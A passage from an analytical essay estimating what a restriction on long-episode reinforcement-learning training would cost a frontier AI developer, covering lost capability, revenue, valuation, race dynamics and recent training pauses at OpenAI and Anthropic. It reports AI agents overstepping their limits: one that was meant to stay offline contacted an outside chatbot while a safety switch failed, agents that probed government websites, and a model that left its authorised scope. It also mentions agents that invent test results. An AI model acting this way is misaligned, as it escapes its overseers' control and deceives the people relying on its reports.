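bits of information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. If each one supplied just one bit, 50,000 tokens would supply about 60,000 times as much information as the repair. A task ten times longer costs about ten times more to attempt but still provides less than one bit. If that were the whole story, a restricted developer could put the compute to much better use.

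However, bits differ in value. Most of what a model learns from another page of text has nothing to do with repairing software, whereas the result of a repair is what the developer cares about. An agent may also need little information to improve. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that RL on mathematics problems worked as well when they trained only a tiny set of added weights as when they trained the whole model. They attributed this to the small amount of information in each episode. DeepSWE's large improvement after six days of training suggests that even so little information can have a large effect. Partial credit can also provide more information per episode, since a score out of twelve requirements can carry up to 3.7 bits.

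Ord's argument is more persuasive about future gains than past ones. In a companion essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total training cost, because they started from almost nothing. Another increase of that size would multiply the total cost by about a million. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

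In its investigation at Anthropic, METR found no clear sign of such a slowdown. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it said it wasn't confident about this. If Ord is right, a developer that accepts the restriction would mostly lose the gains that RL has already produced, but if he is wrong, rivals will keep adding to those gains.

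### Would the gap keep growing?

Suppose the restriction puts a developer eight months behind an unrestricted rival. If it then improves as fast as the rival, it will still be eight months behind in five years. If it improves only 80% as fast, it will fall another 2.4 months behind every year. It might improve more slowly because the rival keeps finding new gains from long episodes, or because the restricted developer has weaker agents to help it build the next model.

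Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on that help. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models did the rating.

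How much faster this makes the company is less clear. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything.

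By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the users' estimates were accurate, we couldn't infer from them how much faster the company moves, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide which ones to run.

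In its report of 5 November, METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty.

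There are good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow earlier, making the recent pace look more impressive. Readers also can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

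METR's central figures still allow a rough calculation. If a rival moves at twice the old pace and AI provides 80% of the increase, a developer with no help from AI would move at 1.2 times the old pace. That is 60% of the rival's speed, so the developer would fall about five months further behind each year. If it kept half the benefit of AI, it would fall about 2.4 months further behind each year. With no help from AI, it would fall behind by about two months a year using METR's low figure for the acceleration, and about six months using the high one.

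A restricted developer would not lose all of this help at once. The restriction applies to how it trains new models, so it could keep using its existing agents to write code and run experiments. But agents go out of date quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot with one task that was particularly easy to score, but if the result is typical, relying on agents only a few months out of date would noticeably slow some of a developer's research.

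### Four months or eighteen?

The four-month figure assumes that the restriction halves the horizon, which is roughly consistent with the larger gains in the open-model experiments. It also assumes that horizons double every four months, that the developer's agents remain about as useful for research as its rival's, and that the rival gains little more from long episodes. A developer could reduce the loss for a while by imitating agents that had already learned from outcomes.

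About thirteen of the eighteen months come from assuming a horizon one-tenth as long, as if the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3 had come from training that the restriction forbids. The other five come from a year without any help from AI, and the gap would keep growing after that.

A fourfold loss, combined with losing half the research help, would mean a delay of a little over ten months after the first year. All three figures assume a four-month doubling time. If the doubling time were seven months, the range would be roughly seven to twenty-eight months.

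## How much revenue and company value depends on autonomous agents?

Coding agents brought in at least 18% of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 and probably bring in a larger share now. No leading developer is known to have published what it earns from agents that work alone for hours, the products the restriction would affect most. Anthropic's stock-market value probably depends on such agents even more than its current revenue does, because investors are paying for growth that chatbots and quick edits seem unlikely to produce.

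### What Anthropic has disclosed

To sell shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts in a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. An amended filing of 2 November added the third quarter, when revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion in the second. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion.

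Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is mostly an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss, which covers running the business, was $693 million. Computing, the largest expense, took up 55% of first-half revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

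Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that in 2025 about $3.8 billion came from usage charges and $789 million from subscriptions. Long tasks are lucrative under this pricing because they use many more tokens. Suppose the agent in the calendar example writes 50,000 tokens over its forty actions. Before each action, the model reads everything written so far, about 25,000 tokens on average, so it reads about a million in total. A quick question to a chatbot might use a thousand. Developers give large discounts on text the model has already read, but the repair still earns far more than the question.

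The split between usage charges and subscriptions doesn't show how much revenue comes from agents, though. A company that pays by use may be sorting emails with one short request each, while a programmer on a monthly subscription may leave an agent running all afternoon. Financial Express reports that customers use Claude for coding, research and analysis, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have broken down its revenue by use. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how many sell coding agents built on Claude.

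### How much comes from agents?

When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion and that of its coding agent, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the total. Claude Code's run rate had been just over $200 million in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025), and Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it had passed $1 billion.

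The 18% figure understates revenue from all coding agents because it leaves out other companies' agents that run on Claude, such as the one in Cursor, a code editor that pays for access to Claude. It could also overstate revenue from long unattended work, because some Claude Code users ask for a small edit and watch it happen. Press estimates that coding brings in at least half of Anthropic's revenue are plausible given Claude Code's growth, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed them, and they don't separate long jobs from short ones either.

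Figures for rival products are older or less direct. The Decoder put Cursor's run rate at $500 million in June 2025, and Cursor's developer announced in November that the run rate had passed $1 billion. Adding this to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice, because Cursor pays the companies whose models it uses. Microsoft said in January 2026 that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, had 4.7 million paying subscribers. At list prices of $10 to $39 a month, they would pay between $0.6 billion and $2.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT subscriptions, and Google bundles its coding agents with other services. Neither is known to have published separate revenue for them.

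The restriction would therefore affect these companies very differently. Google could lose every customer for its coding agents and still have its advertising business, whereas Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI.

### Why being behind costs sales

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic releases models often, and satisfied customers tend to move to the newest one, so a delay to those models would not necessarily have lost it 80% of its revenue. But the middle estimate was that the restriction would put a developer a little over ten months behind after the first year. Its best model would then be about as capable as the models that its rivals' customers had mostly stopped paying for.

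Older ability also loses its price quickly. The investment research firm Morningstar, which AFP cites, calculates that processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026. That is a 34-fold fall in about 22 months, so the price halved roughly every 4.3 months. If the trend continued, a developer that lagged by $L$ months could charge about

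$$2^{-L/4.3}$$

of what the same ability earned when it was new. This comes to 53% after four months, 20% after ten and 6% after eighteen. The restricted developer's own costs would fall too, as chips and software improved, so its profits needn't fall as steeply as its prices. The calculation also covers ordinary text processing, and prices for agent work may behave differently.

Some of the competition would come from open models, which anyone can download. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Epoch AI finds that these lag the best closed models by about four months on average. A developer ten months behind the frontier would then be about six months behind the open models, unless the makers of those models had accepted the restriction too. One open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, already costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

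### How quickly do customers switch?

*Anthropic Has No Moat* (2026), an essay by a software developer who uses Claude every day, argues that a customer can replace one model with another in an afternoon because the software, instructions and data stay on the customer's own computers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

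The best evidence that customers are switching models comes from Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many different models. Open models handled 13% of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. The most likely explanation is that customers moved their easy, high-volume work to cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for hard work. If so, a restricted developer would find it harder to earn revenue, because its models would fall behind on hard work and prices are lowest for easy work.

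Anthropic's third quarter may show how a smaller setback affects revenue. Revenue grew by 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so a developer that falls somewhat behind in a fast-growing market may at first see slower growth rather than a decline. Seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed, and one quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes.

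Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, after subtracting those who left. That doesn't necessarily mean customers are loyal, because higher spending by those who stay can outweigh many departures. If ten customers each spent $100 last year, five left, and the other five now spend $1,800 each, retention is 900% even though half the customers have gone.

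More than half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its platform for building software and at least one of its own applications, which is a better sign of loyalty. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the share at around 30% in late 2025. Staff who have organised their work around an application are harder to move than a program that sends requests to whichever model is cheapest. But if a customer that uses both leaves, Anthropic can lose both kinds of revenue.

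### What could a restricted developer still sell?

Chat, translation, document search and email sorting would probably survive almost unchanged because they need few or no actions. Code completion and quick supervised edits should also hold up well, since Zhu and colleagues found that RL-trained agents had little advantage when limited to a few turns. A developer could also sell code repair that uses a fixed workflow like Kimi-Dev's.

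Developers could preserve some agent products without RL by running the agent several times on each job, but this would cost more. When Song and colleagues ran their agents eight times per problem and picked the best result, the benefit of RL almost disappeared. In July 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic kept about 60% of its direct sales revenue after server and support costs. At that margin, a job that sells for $1 costs about 40 cents to run, and eight attempts would cost up to $3.20. The developer would have to raise the price or take a loss, although customers might pay more for repairs that would otherwise take up an expensive programmer's time.

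Without this training, developers would find it hardest to keep offering agents that build whole systems, test a network's security over many hours or carry out research unattended. These agents may fail on every attempt, and a customer would need a long time to check eight large unfinished projects. Office agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork probably fall in between. Filling in a spreadsheet from a folder of invoices suits a fixed workflow, but preparing a company's accounts from scattered records may not.

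### A worked example

A rough estimate of the lost revenue is

$$\text{annual revenue} \times \text{agent share} \times \text{fraction lost}.$$

The table applies this to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized to $68 billion. The results are only illustrative, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its revenue comes from agents, and even Anthropic doesn't know what fraction customers would take elsewhere.

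| Case | Agent share of revenue | Fraction of agent revenue lost | Loss per year | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 15% | $1.8 billion | 3% |
| Middle | 45% | 40% | $12 billion | 18% |
| High | 70% | 80% | $38 billion | 56% |

The low case uses Claude Code's February share and assumes that most customers hardly notice a short lag. The middle case uses a share slightly below the press estimates and assumes that customers move their longest jobs to a rival but keep using the restricted agent for the rest. The high case assumes that agents make up most sales and that the developer is so far behind that it keeps only a fifth of those sales.

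The formula leaves out the other business that departing customers take with them. It also treats revenue as fixed, although Anthropic's has been growing extremely fast. Suppose a developer earning $68 billion a year would have doubled its revenue within a year, but grows only 50% under the restriction. Even if it loses no existing revenue, it ends the year earning $34 billion a year less than it would have, which is almost as much as in the high case.

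### The computing bills

Losing revenue would hurt Anthropic more because it has agreed years ahead to pay for much of its computing power. Reports of how much it owes range from $54.6 billion to $895.4 billion, mainly because they count different contracts at different dates.

The smallest figure covers commitments that Anthropic could not cancel at the end of 2025. By early 2026 its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, according to Business Standard. AFP describes this sum as the minimum Anthropic must pay and says it could nearly double with cancellable and planned contracts. This fits Muppidi and Hirsch's tally of up to $807 billion, which includes a SpaceX contract that Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Totals in between cover selected suppliers. For example, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* counts more than $500 billion with six partners.

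The $895.4 billion comes from the amended filing and combines purchase commitments with leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has agreed to spend, but the company may not have to pay all of it.

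Of that total, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay this, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but the commitments are sized for a much larger business. In the middle case above, Anthropic would lose about $3 billion of revenue a quarter. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable gifts, was only about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, so the lost revenue would eliminate that profit if costs stayed the same. Anthropic could offset some of the loss by ending flexible contracts or renting out spare capacity, though rental prices might be low if the whole industry had excess capacity.

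### What the share price assumes

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in its initial public offering and raised $81.3 billion. This was the largest offering on record, excluding the extra shares that banks can sell afterwards. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion with those extra shares. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares due to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which implied a value of around $2 trillion.

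The company's value had risen from $380 billion in February, but revenue had risen slightly faster. Investors paid about 27 times the annual revenue run rate in February and 22 times at the November offer price. Multiples this high make sense only if investors expect much more growth.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that in five years Anthropic is a mature company that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and is worth 25 times that profit, or 7.5 times its revenue. If investors want a return of 10% a year and revenue grows at a rate $g$, the company is now worth

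$$V = \frac{7.5 \times \$68\text{ billion} \times (1+g)^5}{1.1^5}.$$

To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, revenue must grow by about 37% a year and reach roughly $320 billion. If revenue grew by 20% a year, the company would be worth about $0.8 trillion, even if it kept all its present revenue. Different assumptions would change these figures considerably, but the required revenue is consistent with the judgment in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the computing commitments.

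Investors are probably counting on autonomous work for most of the extra $250 billion a year, although neither the share price nor the published accounts can confirm this. Chat subscriptions could grow a lot, but competition keeps lowering the price of short requests, so it is hard to see where the money would come from if agents can't take over long jobs.

The valuation may also depend on agents inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus bases the core business plan on AI that improves AI, and he reads it as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the restriction threatens future products as well as current sales, because it weakens the agents Anthropic expects to help build its next models. Analysts disagree widely about the valuation even without considering the restriction. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while Melius Research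 set a two-year target of $155.

### How much do customers gain?

Customers' spending on agents is better documented than their gains. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business. Only 39% said that AI of any kind had affected operating profit, and most of those respondents put the effect below 5%.

Users can also misjudge the benefit. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is no longer a good guide, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with customers' own reports. Even at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in merged code seems to have produced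 a much smaller rise in productivity.

These results don't show what the newest agents are worth, and companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. But they suggest that some of today's spending is experimental and that customers could cut it without losing much. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. If so, part of the growth investors are paying for would never arrive, and a developer that adopted the restriction would give up less than its share price implies.

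## Could one developer bear the cost alone?

A rich developer could probably survive the restriction for several years, but it would be unlikely to stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both held themselves back in 2026, for periods of about a week to four months, and no published figures show that either lost customers because of it. But these cases are weak evidence about the restriction, because none of them limited episode length or the kind of reward.

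### The argument from competition

The argument that a developer will lose to competitors if it holds back depends on several claims. The first is that the restriction makes the developer's models worse or delays them, which the evidence so far supports. The second is that customers, investors and skilled staff move to whoever has the best models. This is at least partly true, since customers seem to pay most for models that can do hard work. The third is that rivals won't follow one developer's example, and the fourth is that a developer far behind has too little money or influence to make anyone else's AI safer. If all of this holds, the restriction ruins one company without stopping others from building the dangerous models.

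*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar argument mathematically. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins the race, so extra safety slows a team down. The winner avoids disaster with probability $s$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much it minds losing.

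Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can win only by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$, which is then also its expected value. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to the rival. The rival therefore cuts corners whenever $es > \Delta$, and the most safety the leader can afford without being overtaken is

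$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or full safety if this exceeds 1. For example, suppose full safety costs ten months, about the middle estimate for the restriction, and the leader is three months ahead, so $\Delta = 0.3$. If the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster ($e = 1$), the leader can afford only 30% of full safety. If $e = 0.5$, it can afford 60%.

In the model, danger usually grows with the number of teams. It also grows when the teams know more about each other's abilities, and AI developers regularly reveal theirs by publishing benchmark scores. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers in second or third place still make substantial sales.

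Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave a less gloomy analysis in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. These pressures are weaker when buyers can't judge safety or when the harm falls on other people, so developers may all invest less in safety than they would collectively prefer. How much they underinvest depends partly on what a careful developer loses if nobody follows it, which the paper calls its exposure. A developer that accepts the restriction alone is fully exposed to that loss.

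### How fast a lead disappears

A modest loss of pace can use up a lead quickly. Suppose a developer is three months ahead but progresses at three quarters of its rivals' pace. It loses a quarter of a month every month, so its lead lasts

$$\frac{3}{1-0.75} = 12 \text{ months}.$$

A developer that starts three months ahead and works at 75% of its rivals' pace would lose its lead after one year and be three months behind after two. At 90% of their pace, the lead would last two and a half years. At 60%, the pace that METR's figures imply for a developer with no help from AI, it would last seven and a half months.

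This calculation includes only the slower pace. The restriction would also make the developer's next model less capable. Even halving the time horizon would set the developer back about four months, which is more than its whole lead.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Constantin (2026) writes in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes a closed programme that gave roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access in the meantime. Anthropic also kept selling its other models.

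In October, Amodei included this delay in a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's sales. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, although most customers couldn't use Mythos for most of that period. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

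But R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos widely. Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions to run other companies' agent programs, and its chatbot had been down for a total of more than a day in the previous 90 days. If the shortage did influence the decision, safety cost Anthropic less than four months of sales.

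An earlier delay may have been much more expensive. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* says the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. By March 2024, Anthropic was selling the most capable publicly available model by some measures. So a developer can recover from losing a lead, although Anthropic could use the same training methods as its rivals while it caught up.

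### OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning

OpenAI's pauses are closer to the restriction because they stopped reinforcement learning itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time, and restarted on 28 August according to the company's later account, *Path to Astra*. OpenAI attributed the pauses to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

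OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had added great cost and delays to frontier research, but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and this cost will continue after the pause. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size.

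The second pause followed an incident that news reports date differently. Singh, in Reuters, gives 2 September, which is probably a typing error. OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, and gave the same date again in October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer.

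On that day, an agent that was supposed to search without internet access sent 18 requests for help to an outside chatbot. An automatic safety switch failed, and staff stopped the agent two and a half hours after receiving an alert. OpenAI ended that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed RL on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

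When training restarted, OpenAI's frontier models no longer had internet access. They now practise on a large indexed collection of saved web pages and on simulated websites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that one company acting alone would find it worth the trouble to cut its data centres off from the internet, because its research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI seems to have avoided the worst of that disruption by building a substitute for the web. It also wasn't acting entirely alone, because Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change.

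OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The length of the delay is unclear, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI hasn't published figures on how many customers or how much revenue it lost through these decisions. Its competitive position doesn't seem to have suffered much at first. Both pauses came during a weak third quarter for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to how impressive Astra was. A developer with a strong model ready for release can evidently stop training for a few weeks without its customers noticing.

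### Anthropic delays pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

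Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Global News reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models but released others to customers, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

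Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had been below the offer price of $83 the week before. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, as the technology blog Tech Trenches points out. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward restraint. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the day's rise came later, which fits buying by index funds.

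Amodei's essay also contained good news for shareholders. He wrote that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors also already knew about the delay, because the prospectus had disclosed in October that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of a new model by more than a month. The share price therefore shows little about how investors would react to the restriction, except that news of a six-week delay did not cause heavy selling.

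Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, but for now the wait it has adopted alone is less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

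### Did the pauses cost much?

Critics of these decisions say outsiders can't check them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start in January, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it considers it little sacrifice to delay a training run that customers never see while new products come out on schedule.

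One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and have plenty of later-stage training to do on them, in which case the pause would fall in a natural gap. Another reader replied that moving so many researchers to safety work is a sacrifice in itself, and a third expected that an employee would expose a fake pause.

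Outside evaluators could settle some of this. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR staff could in principle compare training records with the announced dates. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

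If the critics are right and the pauses set developers back very little, these cases are even weaker evidence about whether a developer could bear the restriction. A company that gives up six weeks during a lull has not shown that it would give up ten months of progress.

### Promises that gave way

Anthropic has already abandoned one commitment that could have put it at a disadvantage if it were the only developer keeping it. It had pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced the pledge with published safety goals and its own assessments of how well it meets them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

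Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model in 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

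Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar ones, according to NDTV Profit's summary in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. These warnings suggest that Anthropic takes the argument from competition seriously. They aren't forecasts, though, because companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus in case shareholders sue over one that was left out. Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants them to join in anything else that slows it down.

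Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised more in August. He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*). OpenAI's second pause is consistent with that promise, but it ended within eleven days.

A developer could also refuse to stop for reasons of safety. In an example from another comment under StanislavKrym's post, a developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

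The weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it, and presumably most believe they are more careful than their rivals. It also applies less to the restriction than to a complete stop. A restricted developer would still build models, hire researchers and publish safety work, and might influence the industry from second place. But it would have less influence at the frontier, which matters more if the most dangerous decisions are made there.

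### What might make it affordable?

Anthropic's cash and the money from its share offering total more than $200 billion. That would cover the middle estimate of lost revenue, about $12 billion a year, for more than a decade if nothing else changed. But Anthropic expects to grow, and has therefore made computing commitments far larger than its cash. Its reserves would cover the loss of some current sales, but probably not a long period without growth.

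Ordinary shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to drop the restriction. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely, through a special class of share. But investors who thought the company was falling behind could still sell, which would make it harder to raise money and reduce the pay of staff who hold shares. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts would likely see Anthropic as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Founder control also protects the restriction only if the founders want it, and Amodei has said he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

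Some customers might pay more for a model that cheats less. A bank that can't use an agent that sometimes invents test results may prefer a weaker but more honest one. Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The evidence from its biological safeguards is discouraging. According to Amodei, they are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. Safety may help more with recruitment. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once candidates gave it as their reason.

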